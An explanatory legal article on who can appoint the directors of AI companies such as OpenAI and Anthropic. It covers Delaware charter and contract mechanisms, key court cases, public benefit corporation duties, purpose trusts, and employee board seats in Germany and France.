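# Who appoints the directors of AI companies: board seats chosen by trusts, foundations, employees and states

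## How seats on a company board are filled

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over a company's business. In most companies the stockholders elect the directors, so whoever holds most of the votes decides who sits on the board. A few AI developers fill their seats differently. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board of the business. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Outside AI, employees and governments have long chosen directors at some companies. These arrangements differ mainly in who holds each power over a seat and who can take that power away.

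### The board and the ordinary vote

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both corporations of Delaware, where many American companies register, so Delaware's rules matter most to them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company or directs the people who do. In practice, executives nearly always run the company from day to day, while the board hires and fires them, sets their pay and approves the largest decisions, such as selling the company or issuing stock.

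Directors act as a group. A meeting requires a majority of them to be present (a quorum), and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's documents require more. A director cannot send a stand-in, a rule that *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) traces to a Delaware decision of 1915. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing.

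By default, the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it provide for a yearly election in which each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. A holder of 51% of the votes therefore normally fills every seat. A candidate with no opponent can win with a single vote, so deciding who stands can matter more than the voting.

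A company can change much of this in its charter (also called a certificate of incorporation), the public founding document that sets its classes of stock and their votes. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, the basic kind. Investors in young companies usually buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to get their money back first if someone buys the company.

### Seats that investors bargain for

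A venture fund, which buys stakes in young companies, usually negotiates for board seats rather than relying on the general vote. The *Voting Agreement* (2020), a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, the American investors' trade body, assumes a charter under which holders of preferred stock elect some directors, holders of common stock elect others, and the two groups together elect the rest. The contract then specifies how particular seats are filled. A named fund picks the person for a preferred seat as long as it keeps a minimum number of shares. The chief executive has a seat only while holding that job. Another seat can go to an outsider acceptable to both sides. Everyone who signs the contract promises to vote for the directors chosen this way.

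Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. The average board had 4.5 members: about two from investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independents. Executives, often the founders, controlled the board in 47% of companies at the first financing, and investors controlled it in 62% by the fourth. In between, there was often a period when neither side had a majority. The median company after its second financing had two executives, two investors and one independent director who could break a tie.

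Ewens and Malenko interpret that independent director as a mediator, an outsider to whom founders and investors give the deciding vote so that neither can exploit the other later. In support, they found that an independent with a tie-breaking vote was 19% more likely when a first-round investor had a record of replacing chief executives. So it is fairly ordinary for a startup to give the deciding vote to someone with no stake in it. A board that a trust elects is unusual because investors and founders need not agree on the person.

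Control of the board also depends on bargaining power. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second financing among companies first funded in 2003, but only about 25% among those first funded in 2013, after a decade in which venture money became more plentiful. An AI developer that many investors want to fund could likewise offer them few seats, though the data end well before the current boom.

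Investors usually also get vetoes over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company or a new class of stock, but a veto can only block a decision. Replacing the chief executive or starting a sale takes a board majority, which is why people pay so much attention to the number of seats.

### Five powers over one seat

Different people can hold the powers to nominate, elect and remove directors, fill vacancies, and observe board meetings. People who speak of "appointing" a director often don't distinguish between these powers.

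Nominating a director means proposing a candidate, who must then win a vote to take office. Under a venture voting agreement, a fund formally only nominates a director, but the other signatories have promised to vote for its nominee, so the nomination in effect decides who gets the seat. Without such a promise, a nominee can lose the vote.

By default, holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. On a staggered board, where only some of the seats come up for election each year, they need cause (roughly, misconduct) unless the charter says otherwise. Where one class of stock elects a director, the Delaware Code lets only that class remove the director without cause. This rule is important to a trust or foundation because its right to elect directors would mean little if the other stockholders could remove them at will.

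When a director dies, resigns or loses the seat, the remaining directors normally choose a replacement. If the seat belongs to a class of stock, the Delaware Code by default lets the remaining directors elected by that class fill it. Under the NVCA model, the seat stays empty until whoever has the right to fill it names someone.

A board observer may attend meetings and may persuade directors, but cannot vote. Kirkland & Ellis (2019), describing a court ruling on liability for a company's prospectus, note that an observer, unlike a director, cannot be voted out by stockholders, because the right to attend comes from a contract, and owes them no duty of loyalty. The duty of confidentiality usually comes from the contract too. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Board Observer* (2025), the venture association's model terms once required observers to treat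 information in a "fiduciary manner", but the association deleted the phrase in 2020.

### Who might choose, besides investors

A non-investor constituency is a group that chooses directors on a basis other than investment in the company. A charity does so on the basis of its mission. A purpose trust, which has no named beneficiaries, does so on the basis of its stated purpose, and a handful of trustees act for it. Employees can point to their work and their dependence on the company, and they are the easiest group to poll. A state acts through ministers or officials, for the public interest or national security.

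The public is hard to give a board seat to because it has no membership list and no ballot. In practice, a "public" seat belongs to whoever acts in the public's name, whether an official, a trustee or a panel, so it matters who chooses them. Employees can vote their representatives out, and ministers in a democracy answer to voters, but trustees may answer to almost no one. At Anthropic, for example, the company picked the first trustees, and the trustees in office pick their successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

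The categories overlap, because employees often own stock and a charity can too. A group is on the list if its right to choose directors comes from something other than owning shares, even if it also owns some.

Founders are a borderline case because they own stock, but a charter can give their shares extra votes. Suppose a founder holds 15% of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder then casts 150 of every 235 votes, or 64%, which is enough to fill every seat in an ordinary election. Most of that power comes from having started the company and written its charter, and only a small part from money the founder has at risk.

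### Four instruments, and who can undo them

A company can give a group such as a trust or foundation an appointment right, the legal power to choose a director, by issuing it a special class of stock. The company's charter creates these shares, which exist mainly to elect directors. Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind, called Class T stock. Morley and colleagues, who include the company's outside lawyers, describe the stock's financial claim as very small. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove points out that the charter is the only standard venture financing document that a company files with a government agency, and that the rest are contracts.

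The board and the stockholders together can usually take away the right to appoint directors by amending the charter, though sometimes the affected class of stockholders must also consent. A merger can have the same effect, because the surviving company may have a different charter. Anthropic's original terms also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

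Under parent control, one organisation, such as a foundation, has the power to choose the board of a company beneath it. Owning most of the votes is the obvious way to get this power, but special rights can also provide it. According to a blogger's guide (jeanne-s, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business. That is far too little to choose the board if each share carries one vote, so its power to hire and fire directors must rest on special rights. A parent can lose control by selling shares or agreeing to give up its rights. The people who can affect its control are therefore those who govern the parent, the officials who supervise it if it is a charity, and any investor whose money it badly needs.

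A board seat granted by contract is the easiest kind to create and probably the easiest to lose. *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (Laster, 2026), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, concerned about eighty friends-and-family investors in a maker of biodegradable packaging. Their round raised some $90 million, and a governance agreement gave their class of stock one director. The investors said that the other parties then repeatedly amended the agreement without telling them, and that the ninth version abolished the seat. Judge Laster dismissed their contract claims in April 2026 because the agreement allowed amendments and nothing in it made the seat permanent. In a separate ruling, Laster let some claims against individual directors proceed (Foley & Lardner, *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc*, 2026), so the investors could still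 sue over the directors' conduct, but not over a contractual right to the seat.

An amendment to a voting agreement can remove a director without mentioning that director's seat. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Voting Agreement Amendment* describes a 2025 case in which the parties to a voting agreement amended it to bar "Conflicted Directors" from the board. The new rule applied equally to every stockholder but removed only one director, an investor's designee. The court upheld the amendment.

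The remaining instrument is a statute, which can require companies to let employees elect directors (codetermination), or give the state a golden share, which carries special control rights and little or no economic value. Stockholders cannot vote to remove a statutory right, but a legislature can repeal it, a court can strike it down, and a company can sometimes reorganise so that the law no longer applies.

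### A board of seven

A hypothetical company has seven directors. Investors elect one through their preferred stock, common stockholders elect two, and a trust elects four through its own class of stock. Each director has one vote, and Delaware's default rules apply.

When all seven directors are present, four votes carry a motion. The trust's four directors therefore win any ordinary vote on which they all agree, including a vote to replace the chief executive. If one of them sides with the other three directors, the rest lose four to three.

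If one of the trust's directors resigns, six directors remain, three from the trust and three from elsewhere, and a majority is still four. A three-three split defeats a motion, so the trust's directors can block motions but can no longer pass them alone. If one of them then misses a meeting, the other side can win three to two. The trust regains its majority by filling the seat, which by default its three remaining directors can do themselves. The longer the trust takes to find a candidate, the longer it goes without a majority.

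Suppose instead that all seven seats are full and the charter requires 75% of the directors to approve a sale of the company. Three quarters of seven is 5.25, so a sale needs six votes. The trust's four directors need two of the other three, and any two directors can block the sale. If one seat is vacant, the threshold depends on whether the charter counts directors in office or total seats. It falls to five votes if the charter counts the six directors in office, but stays at six if it counts all seven seats, which gives every director a veto.

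A trust can also appoint most of the directors without controlling most of the votes. Under the Delaware Code, a charter may give some directors more votes than others. Suppose a trust appoints four of seven directors. If the investors' director had three votes and the others had one each, the three directors from outside the trust would hold five of the nine votes. The board can also grow. Two new seats for the common stockholders would leave the trust with four of nine, so a trust has reason to seek a say over the number of directors as well as who they are.

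### Choosing a director is not instructing one

This arithmetic holds only if the trust's directors vote together, and nobody can order them to. Mayer Brown (2026) says it is a mistake to believe that a designated director should vote in the interests of whoever designated them. Delaware directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and all its stockholders, and a director who favours the appointing group at the other stockholders' expense can breach those duties.

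This rule also applied to the packaging investors, who argued that their agreement implied a duty on their director, a former chief executive of Intel, to vote against deals that hurt them. Laster rejected the argument, partly because the director would then owe loyalty to two parties. The decision also quotes a 1994 guide for directors that applies the same standard to a director elected at the request of a union or a creditor, so the standard doesn't depend on whether an investor chose the director.

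Nominees sometimes surprise their sponsors. When the gas supplier Air Products was trying to buy its rival Airgas over the objections of the Airgas board, it persuaded stockholders to elect three of its nominees to that board. As Laster and Zeberkiewicz recount, the three questioned the other directors, reviewed the numbers, asked for new advisers, and concluded that Air Products' offer was too low.

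Some commentators doubt that the doctrine matches practice. The law firm Honigman observes that parties expect a representative director to voice the sponsor's views, and sees little purpose in class elections otherwise. Sepe, in *Intruders in the Boardroom*, goes further and calls undivided loyalty to common stockholders outdated because so many directors are now backed by a particular group. These views are closer to the doctrine than they look, since a director can argue for the sponsor's view and still vote on an independent judgement of what is good for the company.

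A company's legal form affects what its directors may treat as good for the company. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that directors of such a company need not maximise stockholder value even when they approve a change of control, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). A director elected by a safety-minded trust can therefore lawfully give safety considerable weight, but the trust cannot dictate how that director votes. It can choose people whose judgement it trusts and, if it also has the power to remove directors, replace them afterwards. Their decisions stand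 unless a later board can and does reverse them.

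## What United States law allows

Neither Delaware nor federal law requires a company to let employees, charities or anyone else besides its stockholders choose directors. Delaware permits it, with few limits on the details, if the company's charter provides for it and the group choosing the directors holds at least one share. Some companies have tried to grant similar power by contract instead, which led to a lawsuit that ran from 2023 to 2026 and to a change in the statute while the case was pending.

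### Why the chooser usually holds a share

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* lets a charter move some of the board's powers, and the duties attached to them, to another person or body. For example, a company could let an outside safety council decide whether to release a model, but the council would owe the same duties as directors when making that decision. An outside body that only chooses directors has a narrower role, and the board keeps the decision and most of the legal exposure.

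A trust or foundation can't take a board seat itself, because every director must be a human being. It has to elect someone, usually under section 141(d). That section lets a charter give the holders of any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors and set how long those directors serve. The charter can also give directors unequal votes, so a trust could control a board of seven by electing one director with seven votes if the other six have one each.

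Section 141(d) covers only holders of stock, so a group that owns none must first get a share. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a class of stock can have full votes, limited votes or none, and whatever financial rights the charter gives it. A company can therefore sell investors shares with financial rights and few votes, and issue a trust shares with votes and almost no financial rights. It can accept "any benefit to the corporation" as payment, and the directors' valuation of that benefit is final unless there was actual fraud. The rights of a class can also depend on outside events. Morley and colleagues describe how the number of directors elected by Anthropic's trust was to rise with time or with fundraising. The charter can set out such a schedule at the start, with no further vote at each step.

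Keeping the share's economic value near zero means that investors give up almost no profit and the trust gains no reason to care about the share price. The share also gives its holder the same rights as any other stockholder. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election if the company fails to hold its annual one, and can inspect the company's main records for a proper purpose. A body that had only a promise from the company would have to negotiate for each of these rights.

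Section 221 also lets a charter give votes to holders of bonds or other obligations and treat them as stockholders. In principle, a company could issue a foundation a one-dollar note that gives it the right to elect the board. The foundation would lose that right when the company repaid the note, while a share lasts as long as the company does unless its terms allow redemption or conversion.

It is less clear whether a charter could let an outsider, such as a university, elect two directors without holding a share or a bond. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* allows any charter provision on running the company that isn't contrary to Delaware law, which seems broad enough to permit this. But the rules on elections assume that stockholders vote, and legislators would hardly have needed a special section to let bondholders vote if a charter could give votes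 to anyone. Issuing the outsider a share avoids the question and costs almost nothing.

Nonprofits have more freedom to decide who votes for directors. A nonstock corporation, a common form for a Delaware nonprofit, has members instead of stockholders. It can divide them into classes and count their votes per person or on any other basis. Employees or users could be members. A nonstock corporation has no stock to sell, so a developer that needs billions from investors has to put the nonprofit in control of an ordinary company, as OpenAI did. Tax law limits which nonprofits can do this. A federal tax on excess business holdings generally applies once a private foundation and its insiders hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* by default requires private foundations incorporated there to avoid that tax. Most public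 charities don't face that limit.

### Keeping the seat

Section 141(k) protects a class's directors only against removal without cause. If there is cause, the stockholders as a whole can remove a director whom a trust elected. They gain little by doing so, because by default the remaining directors elected by the trust fill the vacancy.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board must first propose any change to the charter, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would adversely change the powers or special rights of one class of stock, section 242(b)(2) also requires approval by a majority of that class, even if the charter gives the class no vote on amendments. If a trust elects most of the board and holds all of its own class, the directors it elected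 can decline to propose an amendment that would weaken the trust's rights, and the trust can vote against it if they do propose it. A charter can also require more than a majority for some decisions, and if it requires 85% of the stock, changing that requirement takes an 85% vote too.

A charter could avoid the class vote, however. Since a class's rights can depend on a decision by any person or body, the charter could provide that a trust's votes end whenever 85% of the other stockholders choose to end them. That decision would not amend the charter, so the trust would get no class vote. This is one way to reconcile section 242(b)(2) with an override vote like the one in Anthropic's original terms.

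Unless the charter sets the number of directors, the bylaws (a company's internal rules) do, so a trust's opponents may be able to add seats and outvote its directors without amending the charter. A merger can also avoid the class vote, because Delaware courts have held that section 242(b)(2) applies to amendments and not to mergers that leave a class worse off. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders got a class vote on a merger only because the charter gave them one on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A trust would be better protected if the charter included those words and fixed the number of directors.

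Trustees can also deadlock over a candidate. If four trustees split two against two and the trust's documents have no rule for ties, section 217 lets each pair vote half of the shares, which elects nobody. Any of the four can instead ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a tie-breaker.

### The fight over control by contract

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in 2014. The day before the shares began trading, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of decision, covering nearly everything the board might do. The agreement also let him choose candidates for a majority of the board's seats, and it stayed in force after he lost his majority of the votes. A pension fund that owned stock in the company sued.

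In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) ruled for the fund on most points. The company had argued that every contract limits a board, as when a lender forbids dividends, so striking down this agreement would threaten all the others. Laster answered that judges can tell a commercial contract from one that governs a company. This agreement was not part of a business deal, mostly bound the board rather than the company, and gave the board no way to end it. Under an older case, *Abercrombie v. Davies*, such an arrangement violates section 141(a) if it sits outside the charter and substantially limits the directors' freedom to use their own judgement.

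The eighteen consent rights failed as a group, but the terms on board seats had mixed results. Those results matter more to anyone designing an appointment right.

| Term in the agreement | Laster's ruling |
|---|---|
| Moelis may name candidates for a majority of seats | Valid on its face |
| The board must nominate them | Valid on its face |
| The company must make reasonable efforts to get them elected | Valid on its face |
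| The board must recommend them to stockholders | Invalid |
| The board must replace a departing Moelis director with another of his choice | Invalid |
| The board may not grow beyond eleven seats | Invalid |
| Each committee must include his directors in proportion | Invalid |

Roughly, the company could help Moelis present candidates to the stockholders but could not commit the directors to supporting them. Laster added that Moelis could have got most of what he wanted through the charter. Even in 2024, the board could have issued him new preferred stock with many of the same rights, and "a single golden share" would have been enough.

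Many companies had signed similar agreements. The state bar's drafting council started work on a bill within a month, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Adopts Important Amendments to Its General Corporation Law*, and the Delaware House passed it by 34 votes to 7. In a letter supporting the bill, Hamermesh (2024) argued that the uncertainty was too widespread to leave to case-by-case rulings. According to Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments*, much of the criticism concerned a new section 122(18), which lets a company give a stockholder approval powers outside the charter. The change took effect on August 1, 2024, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*.

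Despite section 141(a), section 122(18) lets a company promise its stockholders that it will avoid certain actions, seek someone's consent before acting, or have its board act in an agreed way. A court won't enforce a term against the company if the term conflicts with the charter or would have been unlawful in a charter. A board can sign such a contract without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment normally requires.

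On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in the Moelis case because the fund had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the disputed terms were voidable rather than void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. A court can refuse to hear a stale challenge to a voidable act, and the fund had waited nine years. The justices did not decide whether Laster was right that the agreement violated section 141(a).

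In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make such challenges harder in practice. That has already happened in at least one later case, which Ervine describes on the DealLawyers blog. In that case, the Supreme Court also rejected a stockholder's as-applied challenge to an agreement, because the complaint did not allege that anyone had ever used the consent rights.

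Lawyers differ in how they describe the new section's effect on older agreements. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* describes it as retroactive except for suits that were finished or pending when it took effect, while Hoggatt and colleagues say it is not retroactive. Under either account, the section does not apply to the Moelis agreement.

### A contract with a body that owns no stock

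Section 122(18) covers contracts with "current or prospective stockholders", or with beneficial owners of stock, in that capacity. A union or university that owns no stock and doesn't plan to own any therefore can't rely on it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law Offer Statutory Guidance* agrees and adds that, according to the bill's official synopsis, companies can still use section 122(13), the general power to make contracts. But section 122(13) doesn't expressly override section 141(a). A contract that bound the board to an outsider's nominees would probably still face the test that Laster applied, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on what the result would be in a timely suit.

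The outsider can easily solve this by becoming a stockholder. One share is enough, and a body that has agreed to take a share is arguably already a prospective stockholder.

A company might also sign a contract with a stockholder that gives an outsider a role. Section 122(18) lets such a contract require the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies", and its list of examples, which includes directors and stockholders, doesn't appear to be exhaustive. A founder who holds stock could sign an agreement that requires the company to get an outside panel's consent before enlarging the board. The panel might then have to rely on the founder to enforce the agreement and refuse amendments, which would weaken its oversight.

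A valid contract of this kind can oblige the board to nominate and recommend a person, but stockholders who didn't sign it can still vote for somebody else. A class of stock with the right to elect its own directors avoids this problem.

Section 122(18) also creates a risk for a company that already has a trust. Before the trust's directors have a majority, the existing board could sign a contract that gives a large investor a veto over the dismissal of the chief executive. The trust would keep its seats, because the contract can't override the charter, but the veto would still bind the board after the trust's directors took control. Stockholders can ask to inspect any such contracts. A charter can also prohibit them, as Barnes & Thornburg notes, and anyone setting up a trust has good reason to include that ban.

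### What public benefit status changes

Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* widen what directors may consider but do not change how directors are elected. The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors satisfy their balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it, a test that very few decisions would fail.

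The people whose interests the directors weigh get no legal rights from the exercise. Section 365(b) excludes any duty to them, so someone harmed by a careless product release can't sue the directors for balancing badly. (Other kinds of lawsuit, such as product liability, are a separate matter.)

Only stockholders can bring a balancing claim, though some may have bought shares in order to sue. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs together to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, at a company listed on an exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At a private company worth $500 billion whose shares all have the same price, a 2% holding would cost $10 billion. If the company listed, $2 million worth would be enough, lowering the threshold by a factor of 5,000.

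Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors, but it probably couldn't meet this threshold by itself to bring a balancing claim against them, because it holds few shares, according to Morley and colleagues. It has less need to bring a claim, since it can replace the directors.

A public benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. The public sees that report only if the charter or bylaws require it or the company chooses to publish it.

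Some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that courts already defer to directors of ordinary companies who make careful, unconflicted decisions, including generous ones. Their view seems right for everyday business, but less so when someone offers to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must generally seek the best price, while the July 2026 Chancery ruling freed directors of a public benefit corporation from maximising stockholder value in that situation.

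The same chapter reports a stronger criticism, that nobody has an effective way to hold the directors of a public benefit corporation to the public benefit if they decide to neglect it. The law also gives these directors more discretion, which courts review lightly, so the right to appoint them matters more than it does at other corporations.

### Who can enforce a purpose trust

In a normal trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Courts traditionally refused to recognise a noncharitable trust without identifiable beneficiaries, partly because nobody could sue to enforce it, but most American states now permit trusts for a declared purpose. Delaware does so in section 3556 of title 12 of its code. According to *Amoral Drift*, since a purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue, the person who creates it has to appoint an enforcer, or a court will. Charitable trusts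 differ because a state attorney general can enforce them.

Anthropic's trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this choice "curious". Stockholders might sue trustees whose decisions cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who tolerate unsafe and profitable conduct. The company isn't an obvious enforcer either, because its board would have to authorise a suit against the trustees, who elected a majority of its members.

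A purpose trust doesn't require this choice. A founder who worried about lax trustees could presumably name a university or a safety institute as an additional enforcer. Even then, a judge would have little to measure a decision against if the trust's purpose were as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity. An enforcer would struggle to prove that the trustees had elected the wrong director, but would have a better case if they had left seats empty for a year.

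### Whom a chosen director serves

A Delaware director owes loyalty to the whole company, no matter who appointed them. *In re Trados* (2013), another of Laster's decisions, concerned a translation software company whose investors wanted different things. Its venture investors held preferred stock that entitled them to $57.9 million before the common stockholders received anything, and people from the venture funds sat on its board. In 2005 the board agreed to sell the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders received the other $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing.

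Laster held that the preferred stockholders' special rights were contractual and that, beyond honouring that contract, the directors had to work for the common stockholders, who own whatever value is left over. Six of the seven directors had a conflict of interest, and the board had made no real effort to treat the common stockholders fairly. The directors still won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so it was fair to pay its holders nothing.

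This reasoning limits what groups other than investors can expect from a board seat at an ordinary corporation. A director elected by employees could argue for higher wages because they help the company in the long run, but could not openly favor workers over stockholders. This part of *Trados* fits OpenAI's business and Anthropic poorly because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with others rather than put them first.

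The reasoning about conflicts in *Trados* applies better here. The venture directors were conflicted because of their jobs and financial interests in the funds, and being chosen by the funds would not have been enough. Similarly, under section 144 of the Delaware Code, which the state rewrote in 2025, the fact that an interested party designated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director lacks independence. A trustee who also sat on the company's board would be closer to the position of the *Trados* directors, because the trustee would owe duties to both the trust's purpose and the company. Keeping trustees off the board avoids this problem.

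Section 144 also treats anyone entitled to select a majority of the directors as a controlling stockholder, even if they have no money in the company. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both appear to qualify. (Stock exchanges define a controlled company separately.) When a company deals with its controller, or gives it a benefit that the other stockholders don't share, the directors can protect the deal from challenge by getting approval from a committee of disinterested directors or from the disinterested stockholders. Otherwise they may have to prove that the deal was fair. Such deals could be fairly common for a foundation that receives money, services or stock from the business it controls, but they will be rare for a trust with no financial interests.

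### Seats for employees

Since 1919, Massachusetts law has allowed a manufacturing company to adopt bylaws under which its employees nominate and elect one or more fellow employees to the board. Few companies have done so. A Delaware company can achieve much the same result by issuing a class of stock to a trust that votes as the employees direct.

Members of Congress have proposed requiring companies to have directors elected by employees. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 Accountable Capitalism Act would require companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40% of their directors. Senator Tammy Baldwin's 2018 Reward Work Act would let employees elect a third of the directors at publicly listed companies. Sponsors have reintroduced both bills, but Congress has passed neither.

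Neither bill was written with a company like Anthropic in mind. Forty percent of a seven-member board is 2.8 directors, or three seats in practice. If a trust already elects the other four, investors would elect no directors unless the company enlarged its board.

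## What European law requires and forbids

Most member states of the European Union require some companies to let employees choose some of their directors, which the US Congress has never done. Several of these states require it only at state-owned companies. The EU has no general rule on who chooses a company's board. In 1972 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed employee participation at large public companies across the bloc, but governments never agreed and the Commission eventually withdrew the plan. National company law therefore decides the matter, and it varies so much that what a trust could do depends mostly on the country and legal form a developer chooses.

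EU law mostly sets limits. Treaty rules on the free movement of capital restrict the privileges a government can reserve for itself in a company. Freedom of establishment lets founders register a company in one member state and do most of its business in another, under the first state's board rules. A 2022 directive affects whom an appointing body can choose, without changing who holds the power to appoint. It requires large listed companies to give the under-represented sex at least 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all seats, by June 2026.

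### Employee seats in Germany

A German stock corporation (AG) has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers and can require its approval for certain transactions. Shareholders elect the whole supervisory board at a small company, but employees choose one third of it above 500 employees and half above 2,000, according to Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025). The same thresholds apply to the GmbH, the private limited company that most German start-ups use. A GmbH without a supervisory board must create one when it passes 500 employees.

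The one-third rule is in section 4 of the One-Third Participation Act, available in English as worker-participation.eu's *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2024). The rule on half the seats comes from the Codetermination Act of 1976, which also sets the size of the board at twelve members for companies with up to 10,000 employees, sixteen for up to 20,000 and twenty above that. Trade union representatives take two or three of the employee seats. At least one other employee seat must go to a senior manager, according to lecture notes from FAU (2026), the university of Erlangen and Nuremberg, so the employee side doesn't always vote together.

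Employees with half the seats still have slightly less than half the power, because of the rules on the chair. Electing a chair takes two thirds of all the members. If nobody gets that many votes, the shareholders' members choose the chair alone and the employees' members choose the deputy. If a board of twelve then splits six to six on a motion, it can vote again. If the second vote is also a tie, the chair gets an extra vote, which decides the motion seven to six. The shareholders' members can therefore win every ordinary vote as long as none of them defects.

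Appointing managers takes longer. On the first ballot, a candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the members, or eight on a board of twelve. If that ballot fails, a small committee drawn from both sides proposes a compromise, and a simple majority of the members is then enough. The chair can use the extra vote only in a third round.

Many AI developers would be slow to reach these thresholds, since a company can be worth billions of euros with a few hundred employees. Under the prevailing reading of the statutes, only employees in Germany count. In *Erzberger v TUI* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a German travel group could exclude its employees abroad from the board elections. The 1976 Act adds subsidiaries' employees to the parent's total, but the One-Third Participation Act does so only if the parent has a formal control agreement with the subsidiary or has legally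 integrated it.

Companies with mainly political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims are also exempt. A nonprofit research laboratory might qualify, but a developer that sells subscriptions would probably have trouble showing that its aims are mainly scientific.

### How much a German company can give away

Germany also lets shareholders appoint supervisory board members without a vote. Under section 101(2) of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), the articles of association (the German counterpart of a charter) can give this right either to a named shareholder or to whoever holds particular shares. In the second case, the shares must be registered and transferable only with the company's consent. Together, these rights can cover at most one third of the shareholders' seats.

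The cap is hard to avoid because section 23(5) lets the articles depart from the Act only where the Act expressly allows it. Delaware law, by contrast, generally lets a company's charter depart from the statutory defaults unless the law forbids it.

Within the cap, the right is quite strong. The holder can recall and replace its appointee at any time. The general meeting of shareholders can't remove that person while the holder still meets the conditions in the articles, although a court can do so for serious cause. By contrast, the general meeting can remove elected members without a reason by three quarters of the votes cast, unless the articles set a different majority. Shareholders also generally can't abolish a named holder's appointment right without that holder's consent. The publisher Duncker & Humblot, summarising a monograph on these rights, refers to their "eternal character".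 The monograph finds that they are the exception in Germany but far from unheard of, and argues against banning them.

In 2007 the shareholders of ThyssenKrupp, a steelmaker, gave the Krupp foundation the right to appoint board members. The foundation then owned about a quarter of the company. Other shareholders sued over the change and lost.

As in Delaware, an appointed member must act in the company's interest and is free to ignore the appointer's instructions, though the power to recall the member somewhat limits that freedom in practice.

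### France: the company form matters more than the thresholds

France requires large companies to have a small number of employee directors. The rule applies to companies that, for two years running, have had at least 1,000 permanent employees in France or 5,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. A company must have one employee director if its board has eight or fewer other members, and two if it has more. On a board with nine other members, two employee directors hold 18% of the votes, while employee representatives hold 50% of the seats at a German company with 2,001 employees. Separately, a listed French company whose staff own more than 3% of its shares must have a director who represents those employee shareholders.

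These rules cover the *société anonyme* (SA), the form that most listed French companies use. In an SA, the shareholders' meeting can dismiss a director at any time and without cause, and the articles can't take that power away. A majority of shareholders could therefore remove a director chosen by a trust whenever they wanted.

French law requires a simplified company (SAS), the form French start-ups favour, to have a president, and leaves almost everything else about its management to the articles. The articles could, for example, create a board of seven and let a foundation with one share appoint and dismiss four of its members. The rules on employee directors don't apply to an SAS. If the company has a works council, an elected body that represents staff, the council's delegates can attend meetings of whichever body the articles specify, where they can speak but not vote.

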